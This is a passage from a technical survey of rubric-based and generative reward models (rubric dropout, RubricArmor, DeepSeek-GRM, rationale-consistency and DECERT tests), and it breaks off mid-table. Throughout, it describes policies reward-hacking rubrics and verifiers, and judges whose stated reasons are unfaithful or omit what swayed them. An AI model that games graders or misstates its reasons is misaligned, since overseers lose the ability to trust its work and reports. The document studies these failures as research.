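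Rubrics written by models often omit requirements. *C2* (2026) examined 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B, with reviewers unaware of which model had written them, and found that 21.3% left out an important requirement of the prompt. Training the model to write rubrics cut this to 10.0%. A program can enforce some requirements that a rubric omits. When training policies on rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts reward from answers longer than 4,096 tokens, with the penalty reaching 0.5 at the 8,192-token limit.

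Rubrics don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small policy on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions. Its answers became 33% shorter, while the number with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Those figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they come from the checkpoint that did best of ten on the same 81 prompts. Precise instructions also probably leave less room for padding than an open-ended medical question does.

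Readable criteria made most of this analysis possible. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a rubric's verifier marks each criterion separately, so researchers could check the marks, sort the false ones, and delete the evidence for the true ones. They could also add up the weights and see how little went to avoiding faults. But they didn't discover the problem by reading rubrics. They found the false marks by using stronger judges, and saw that something was missing when they used judges without the rubric.

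### Dropping criteria at random

Other researchers soon proposed remedies. The simplest comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, who remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

R = sum of m_k × w_k × g_k / sum of m_k × w_k

All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Dropping criteria is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, from earning a reward every time. An answer that is better in many respects still does well whichever criteria remain.

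The mathematics supports this only up to a point. If the method drops each criterion with probability f, the expected advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) merely shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's scaling then undoes. What remains is noise, with variance

f × (1 − f) × sum of w_k² × δ_k²

where δ_k is the difference between the answer's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark. The noise is largest when an answer's lead depends on a single heavy criterion, and noise slows learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition and don't claim that it explains their results.

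They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers on benchmarks from outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from Sonnet peaked at step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table compares that policy with one trained with about half the criteria dropped.

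| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The best scores hardly differ in medicine, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little there. Most developers wouldn't know when to stop, since the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, though they might be able to tell from the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

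Many rubrics contain redundant criteria, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was exploiting those criteria.

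However, dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger judge in these experiments also used rubrics, so it could miss the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the omissions in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps for up to seven rounds.

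1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
2. A repair model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses reward. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and leaves the other valid criteria intact.

In one example, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric catches the error.

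On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher reward 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out the bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and the repairs made the rubrics worse on two of the nine sets.

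Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Unrepaired rubrics | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Best rival method | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

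The judge here, GPT-4.1, compared answers without using the rubrics and preferred every trained policy to the original, even those trained with unrepaired rubrics. This qualifies the result from Mahmoud and colleagues, where judges without rubrics preferred the original model. General conversation may be less vulnerable than medicine, or training may have been too short to do much damage.

As Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect. Gains that remain after correcting for length are unlikely to come from padding, but the experiments did not track how often the verifier gave undeserved credit over the course of training. The attacker is also a language model that predicts what a policy might do, so it may miss weaknesses that a policy finds during training.

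### Rubrics that change with the policy

MetaRubric uses the policy's own answers to find weaknesses. After their deletion test, Fan and Yoon changed how the verifier gives credit. It now scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present at all, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

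In the acidosis example, if B mentioned 150 mEq without recommending it, B would get no credit for the recommendation as long as the verifier noticed the omission in at least one of its three scores. Because the same verifier gives all three scores, a second model provides a more independent check. It answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, and the policy earns extra reward when the second model can recover the facts from that answer. A further factor lowers the reward for irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers, which covers some of what the rubrics omit.

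The rubrics change between stages of training. The types of criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, within limits that keep an optional point from outweighing an essential one. Another model rewrites criteria that the policy's answers have shown to be ambiguous, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it brings the marks on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

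With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, rose to 76.8%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary GRPO. But three other training algorithms that use none of these components reached between 76.2% and 76.6%. The lead was somewhat clearer on the accuracy portion of HealthBench-Hard, where the method scored 10.3%, compared with 7.2% for GRPO and 9.7% for the best of the others. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

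During training on HealthBench, the procedure rewrote 45% of the criteria, which physicians had originally written. The final rubric is still readable, but it is a poor record of what produced the policy. When Fan and Yoon retrained the 4-billion-parameter model from the start with the final rubric, its HealthBench-Hard accuracy rose only from 8.8% to 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full procedure and 10.6% for ordinary GRPO. The changes seem to have helped because each one suited the mistakes the policy was making at the time. To find out what such a policy was rewarded for, a reader would have to go through every version of the rubric and the answers that prompted each change.

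## DeepSeek-GRM: a reward model that writes its criteria and critique

DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads a prompt and the answers together, writes criteria for judging them, critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. A rubric, by contrast, fixes the criteria before the policy answers the prompt. Researchers call DeepSeek-GRM a generative reward model because it outputs text, from which a program extracts the score. *ConsistRM* (2026) lists "enhanced interpretability" among the main reasons for the interest in such models.

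### Critiques before scores

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in a single pass through the network, without first reasoning in words. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the layer that produces words, which developers usually remove, and added a numerical output beside it. Their model, CLoud, writes a critique of an answer, then uses the numerical output to compute a reward from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

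CLoud first learned to imitate critiques from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. It then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and Ankner and colleagues trained it on those with

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × imitation loss

where the second term keeps the model able to write critiques. On RewardBench, CLoud beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion.

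It's less clear that the critique determines the reward. When DeepSeek's researchers built their own version of CLoud, its sampled critiques varied a lot but the reward hardly changed. Unless those critiques agreed in substance, the reward can't have depended much on them.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, removed the numerical output. Their model reads two answers, writes its reasoning and picks the better one. They trained it on its own reasoning, sorted by whether the verdict matched the dataset's label. One version, trained to imitate only the reasoning that led to correct verdicts, reached 67.4% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, no better than before training. Another, trained to prefer reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones, reached 73.9%. But an ordinary reward model and a version that picked the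 winner without giving reasons did about as well, so writing out the reasoning didn't improve accuracy on data similar to the training data.

They did make some verdicts easy to check. One prompt asked for two animal species that live in the ocean, and one answer named two while the other named three. The untrained model praised the longer list as more comprehensive, but the 73.9% version preferred the shorter one because the user had asked for two.

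### One judgement from prompt to score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. Its instructions list four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance. The model must add weighted criteria specific to the query, which Liu and colleagues call principles, then analyse the answers and put each answer's score in a box that a program can find.

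In an example from the DeepSeek-GRM paper, a user wants a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence. The first term is 3, each even-numbered term n equals 1 + n/2, and each later odd-numbered term is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. The third term is therefore 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. One answer computes this correctly, while the other adds an extra n and gets 11. DeepSeek-GRM judged the pair three times.

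| | Criteria it wrote for the task | Buggy function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Correct sequence (40%), base cases (20%), loop logic (20%), output format (20%) | 8 | 8 |
| Sample 2 | Correct sequence (40%), structure and readability (30%), edge cases (20%), efficiency (10%) | 5 | 9 |
| Sample 3 | Same as sample 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | | 20 | 27 |

In sample 1, DeepSeek-GRM marked the same line as wrong in both functions, although the line is right in one of them, and gave the functions equal scores. In samples 2 and 3, it identified the real error. The correct function's total score is seven points higher.

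Sample 2 tells a reader where the bug is, which a bare score would not. The weights are less informative because they are only words in the text, whereas in ArmoRM a program applies the weights to the scores. In sample 2, DeepSeek-GRM wrote its comments and then gave scores of 9 and 5 without scoring the separate criteria.

### Training on the verdict alone

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested whether good criteria improve judgments. They had GPT-4o write criteria for RewardBench's "Chat Hard" prompts and kept those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict.

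| Accuracy on Chat Hard | No added criteria | Judge's own criteria | GPT-4o's selected criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

The results in the last column are somewhat inflated because the selection used the test's own labels. Still, they suggested that a model could judge better if it learned to write better criteria, and DeepSeek-GRM was trained to do so in two stages.

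1. In the fine-tuning stage, an older DeepSeek model judged each training example three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgements with a wrong verdict, and examples on which all three were right, since those were too easy. They also collected judgements from a model that had seen the right verdict in advance. DeepSeek-GRM learned to imitate the 186,000 judgements that remained, along with about a million ordinary instructions.
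2. In the reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek-GRM wrote its own criteria and critiques for 237,000 examples and received a reward for each attempt. The algorithm was GRPO.

For an example with two or more answers, the reward in the second stage is

reward = +1 if the best answer alone gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise

The formula includes the scores and the label, but not the criteria or the critique. In the JavaScript case, sample 1 would earn −1 for its tie, and samples 2 and 3 would earn +1. Suppose a fourth sample gave the same scores as sample 2 but falsely claimed that the buggy function fails when n is 0. It would also earn +1. With these four rewards, GRPO gives sample 1 an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, so training would encourage the false critique as much as the accurate ones.

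DeepSeek-GRM's training also penalises the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version. This keeps the output in the right format, and with weaker penalties the model failed on some kinds of prompt. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a critique is true, and the fine-tuned model had learned partly from critiques written to justify a verdict already known. Liu and colleagues noticed that these critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. DeepMind researchers had warned in their 2018 agenda against training reward models to rationalise in this way.

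The text plausibly matters anyway. DeepSeek-GRM writes its scores last, so they can depend on everything before them. A critique that finds a real bug makes the right verdict more likely, so training should indirectly favour such critiques. The results partly support this. A version that wrote no principles averaged 67.5 across four benchmarks, compared with 69.9 for the full model. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard also rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used principles from DeepSeek-GRM.

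So the principles are useful on average, but that doesn't show whether a particular critique gives the real cause of its verdict. Testing this would require editing the critique and seeing whether the scores change, which Liu and colleagues did not try. They did replace the principles with selected ones from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell slightly, from 78.3% to 77.0%. A person can therefore substitute their own criteria and the model will still work, though nobody checked how closely it followed them.

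In another example from the paper, a user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. In one answer, the assistant admits that it has no access to live prices and explains where to find them. In the other, it gives new "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first answer higher, 7 to 5, although its critique also credited the new prices with accuracy, which it had no means of checking. The benchmark's label favours the second answer, so the verdict counts as an error and would have earned a reward of −1 in training.

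DeepSeek later described the underlying problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a generative reward model to find errors in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's own reward depended on the format of its output and on how close its score was to an expert's. The team points out that when a proof is flawed, the model can earn full reward by predicting the right score while "hallucinating non-existent issues".

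Their remedy was to train another model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such analyses. It checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues then multiplied its rating into the reward:

reward = format × closeness of score × quality of analysis

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that scores could be accurate without sound analyses, although the meta-verifier that measured the improvement had also supplied the training signal. Alibaba's Qwen team has measured more directly how often right verdicts come with wrong reasons. Even a sound analysis may not have produced the score, since the meta-verifier checks only that the errors are real and serious enough.

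### Thirty-two critiques and a filter

An ordinary reward model returns the same number however often it scores an answer. DeepSeek-GRM's text varies from sample to sample, and Liu and colleagues use the variation to improve the score. They sample k judgements, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and add up the results:

final score of answer i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

where S_i,j is the score that answer i gets in judgement j. With 32 judgements, the final score can take any whole value from 32 to 320, so it can register smaller differences than a single score out of ten.

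A second network, the meta reward model, filters out poor judgements. It reads each judgement and returns a number estimating whether its verdict is right. Only the better-rated half of the judgements then count towards the vote. In the JavaScript case, it rated sample 1 at −15.8, sample 2 at 1.3 and sample 3 at 1.7. Dropping sample 1 would leave the correct function ahead by 19 to 12.

The table compares results on RewardBench, the two parts of the PPE benchmark (human preferences and questions with checkable answers), and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The RewardBench figures leave out some older test sets, which is why ArmoRM scores higher here than the 89.0 in its own paper.

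| | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary reward model on Gemma-2-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
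| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The ordinary reward model in the second row was trained on nearly the same preference data as DeepSeek-GRM. With a single written judgement, DeepSeek-GRM scored only 1.3 points higher on average. It did much better on RMB but about seven points worse on checkable questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models pick up hidden features of right answers, whereas DeepSeek-GRM has to work through the reasoning in its critique. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the right answer to compare against, its accuracy on the checkable questions rose to 91.6%.

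The reported gain from 32 votes and the filter is 4.9 points over a single randomly sampled judgement, which averages 67.9. A single judgement averages 69.9 if DeepSeek-GRM always picks the most likely next word. Compared with that, the gain from 32 votes is 2.9 points with the filter and 1.1 without it.

Voting over 32 samples from DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5 on RewardBench, about the same as one judgement from a version with 671 billion parameters (88.4). But the larger version was fine-tuned on less data and had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't establish that extra samples are a better use of computing power than extra parameters.

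DeepSeek-GRM takes more computation than an ordinary reward model because it writes a whole passage instead of computing one number, and 32 votes require 32 passages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to use it to train policies at large scale. Running the samples in parallel saves time, but each one still adds computation.

Voting also makes the score harder to interpret. The final score is a sum over several critiques, so no single critique explains it, and the critiques may cite different principles or contradict each other, as samples 1 and 2 do about the correct function. In the JavaScript case, the seven-point lead came from two critiques that identified the bug, but one critique scoring 10 to 3 and two ties would give the same lead. A reader could count how often each principle appears across 32 critiques, but that wouldn't measure how much each principle affected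 the score. The filter, which accounts for most of the gain over a single judgement, excludes half of the critiques from the vote using scores from an ordinary, opaque reward model, with no explanation.

### Policies trained on written verdicts

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on benchmarks and left policy training to future work. Other developers soon trained policies on generative reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes one built on Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, rates the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a six-point scale. Its own training reward is

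reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in rating 1 − error in rating 2 − error in ranking

where each error is the distance from the label. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the reasoning could be entirely wrong without any loss of reward.

Voting would multiply the number of judgements needed in training. In NVIDIA's setup, for example, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 judgements per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with its neighbours. That still takes 2,048 judgements per step, and 32 votes on each comparison would raise the number to 65,536. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which follows a similar recipe, compares every pair to get a better training signal.

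The policy's private reasoning was also a bigger problem than its answers. It grew rapidly even though the reward model never saw it. NVIDIA added a bonus for attempts that were shorter than the others at the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek dropped ordinary reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself now serves as a generative reward model, using rubrics to judge tasks that a program can't check. The same network therefore learns both to write answers and to judge them. The report says this provides "highly robust scoring" and requires few human labels, but its description of the method includes no measurements of either.

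Merging the two networks has a drawback for an inspector because it removes the separation of reward and behaviour that the 2018 agenda presented as an advantage. If one network does both jobs, the same error could lead it to write a bad answer and then rate it highly.

A judge that reasons well on a benchmark does not necessarily train a better policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to name only the winner. At all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. A majority vote over 5 or 16 samples improved the reasoning judges' accuracy only modestly, so Raychev and colleagues used one sample per comparison when they trained policies.

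In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that gave no reasons did better. When the judge and policy had four billion parameters each, the policy trained on verdicts without reasons peaked at an Elo rating of 961 (a measure based on wins in paired comparisons). The one trained on verdicts with reasons peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued.

The written reasons may not have caused the worse results. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one to imitate the right verdict and the other with reinforcement learning. The ratings came from a larger model that also gave verdicts without reasons, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

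Human explanations can help train a reward model's critique as well as its verdict. HelpSteer3's raters explained each of their choices, and *RRC* (2026) uses those explanations as examples of reasoning for generative reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a reward model that learned from written human feedback with one trained only on outcomes, by using each to train the same seven-billion-parameter policy. Four language models judged the results. The policy trained with the first reward model led by an average margin of 12.92%, and its answers were shorter, so padding doesn't explain the lead.

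## Qwen's rationale test: right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models such as DeepSeek-GRM can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared models' reasons with those human annotators gave for their own verdicts on the same answers.

### Matching reasons one to one

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split its annotators' comments into separate points, keep concrete faults that a reader could find in the answers, drop vague remarks such as "overall poor", and merge duplicates. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 examples from general conversation, code, science and languages other than English, each with three to seven of these points.

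The model under test reads two answers, lists five reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Another model then scores how well the list covers each human point, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully covered). Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a sweeping remark can't earn credit for several. For one example,

rationale consistency = sum of the matched scores / number of human points

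and the overall figure is the average across examples.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three shorter slogans under a heading that labels them as ads of under 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

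| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
| A's ads run over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

o3-mini liked B's emoji and its clearly labelled options. It also credited B with respecting the limit because the heading mentioned 100 characters, whereas o3 compared the actual lengths. (A's first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags.) Both models get full marks for the verdict, but a policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to put the same heading above ads of any length.

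### Nineteen models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, but its consistency was much lower. Developers have since released newer models, so the best score today may be higher.

The ranking seems fairly solid. Scores were almost identical when DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model in matching the reasons. On 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85).

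The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a valid reason that no annotator mentioned doesn't count towards the score. The human points also pool several people's comments. In the paper's example about a claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister, the checklist has three points, but one of the three annotators, as quoted, raised only one of them and would have scored 0.33. Some human points are also debatable. The user who wanted ads wrote "count limit 100" without specifying characters, and if the limit was 100 words, A never broke it. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons are wrong.

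### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons

Wang and colleagues next trained two Qwen3 models as reward models on HelpSteer3, using GRPO. One version of each earned a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other version's reward was

reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the reasons that match human points come early in the model's list. Suppose the annotators made four points, and the model's first, second and fourth reasons match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the four human points, which is 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, it would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36.

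| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training the model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It stopped locating errors and wrote remarks like "the code has a logical error", or praised the winner without mentioning the loser. Both versions earned nearly the same reward for verdicts throughout training, so the problem couldn't be seen in the verdicts. Checking evidence takes more work than using simpler cues, which picked the right answer about as often.

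Rewarding the reasons reversed the decline, but the improvement over the untrained model was 12 points on HelpSteer3 and only 1.4 on creative writing. The model may have learned in large part which faults HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

It also became a better judge. The larger model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, compared with 84.9% for the verdict-only version. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it scored 82.0% against 75.7%. Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each version. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy trained with the new reward model scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only version scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to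 chance.

They also tried rewarding the reasons without the verdict. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### Good reasons and real reasons

That failed run shows that a model can write a good list of reasons without basing its verdict on them. Rationale consistency measures whether the reasons match human ones, not whether they produced the verdict, and Wang and colleagues tend to conflate the two. A judge could choose B because it was shorter, then list all four human points and score 100%. If o3-mini did choose B for its emoji and heading, its list scored 0 despite accurately explaining the verdict.

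The paper calls right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which could cause another confusion. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to hide different aims. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests a hidden aim, since the model wrote down its shortcut openly. Under Hubinger's 2020 proposal, inspectors would look for deception in the usual sense, and high rationale consistency is not evidence that such deception is absent.

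A researcher has to alter a model's reasons to find out whether they cause its verdict. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, inserts reasoning that argues for a different position and checks whether the model's position changes. Most experiments on judges have been less direct.

The simplest test is to remove the reasons. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a generative reward model whose accuracy dropped to 73.9% when its developers switched off its written reasoning. A version that kept its reasoning but was trained with a cruder reward still reached 78.2%. The difference was largest in mathematics, at 65.3% against 75.2%. So writing reasons helps the model judge, especially where it has to work something out. But this test doesn't show whether a particular reason mattered, since a model might benefit from the extra computation whatever it wrote.

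*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares judges' verdicts before and after they write their reasoning. When a judge opened with a verdict, its reasoning led it to the other answer on at most 5.5% of pairs, so most of what it wrote defended a choice it had already stated. In cases where the judge opened without a verdict, the researchers also forced it to choose immediately. The judge then mostly picked whichever answer came first, and swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of its verdicts. Writing the reasoning first clearly changed many of these verdicts, but swapping the answers still reversed 47.5% of them.

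*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that even when a judge writes its reasons first, it commits to a verdict in that prose and then only copies it into the verdict field. If deleting the last few sentences changes the verdict, that might therefore reveal little about the reasons at the start.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to directly swapping a judge's reasoning. Its judge reasons in compressed internal vectors instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion in the rubric, had the judge reason under the changed rubric, and then inserted that reasoning into a judgement that still used the original rubric in its prompt. Across 398 pairs, the judge's preference moved towards the answer that the changed criterion favoured. This is good evidence that reasoning can determine a verdict, although people can't read this judge's reasoning.

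Even if a judge's stated reasons influence its verdict, they may omit other influences. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a false date to each of two answers to the same question. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels about the author, such as "human expert", also shifted its verdicts. No explanation from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any condition. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

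These judges had to state the verdict before the reason, so the reasons couldn't have caused the verdicts, but an honest explanation could still have mentioned the date. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran similar tests on summaries, using true labels, false labels and meaningless badges, and found that both explanations and rankings shifted towards the labels. To reduce this effect, their judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, can't edit them afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. This made it much less sensitive to labels. The design is promising because it ties the score to text a person can read, although a biased judge could still select quotations that favour one summary.

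Tests of a judge's internals have the same problem. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) shows that researchers can predict a judge's verdict from its internal signals and flip the verdict by changing those signals. The paper does not claim that the judge uses them to reach a verdict when no one intervenes.

### DECERT: checking reasons without human ones

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to using human reasons as the standard, because a judge's reason can be valid even if it differs from the annotators', or resemble theirs but rest on a false claim. Their method, DECERT, tests whether a judge's reasons justify its verdict and gives each rationale three scores.

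- Soundness: a checking model tests whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim beneath it.
- Coverage: another model, which hasn't seen the rationale, lists up to six important differences between the answers. The score is the weighted share of these that the rationale addresses with sound claims.
- Decision support: the rationale must establish enough to settle the verdict, even if everything it leaves out favours the other answer.

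The last score uses fixed weights. For code they are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge picks A and establishes only that A is more correct. B might be better on everything else, so A's lead could be as low as 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the reasons don't settle the matter. If the judge also establishes that A is clearer, the worst case is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and A wins whatever the rest would show. DECERT rescales this lead to run from 0 to 1 and combines the scores as

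quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

so a rationale that fails badly on one of them can't make up for it on the others.

For each training pair, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgements and taught the reward model to prefer the better ones. A right verdict always outranked a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst, so the model could also learn from examples that verdict-only training would waste. Adding these pairs raised the share of examples that the model judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

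Sun and colleagues also edited one answer slightly to change an important fault, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. A judge built on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after; for one built on Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. So the trained judges were less likely to give a stock explanation. But they didn't test whether changing the rationale would change the verdict, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

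### EnGRICH: stretching a few human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep human reasons as the standard but try to need fewer of them. Of their 60,000 training comparisons, 12,000 come with a human critique. From these they train an assistant called MetaCritic, which lists the key points that a good critique of any given pair should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

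Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9 = 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect point, it would have scored 6/8 = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of this score if the verdict is right, and 0 if the verdict is wrong, however good the critique is.

When every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no training signal. The reward model then revises one critique, given MetaCritic's marks but not the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original.

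Li and colleagues compared their method with verdict-only training and with the reward proposed by Wang and colleagues, then trained a policy on each resulting reward model. All the reward models in the table started from Gemma-3-12B.

| | Reward model, average of seven benchmarks | Policy, IFEval | Policy, AlpacaEval 2 | Policy, Arena-Hard v2 creative writing |
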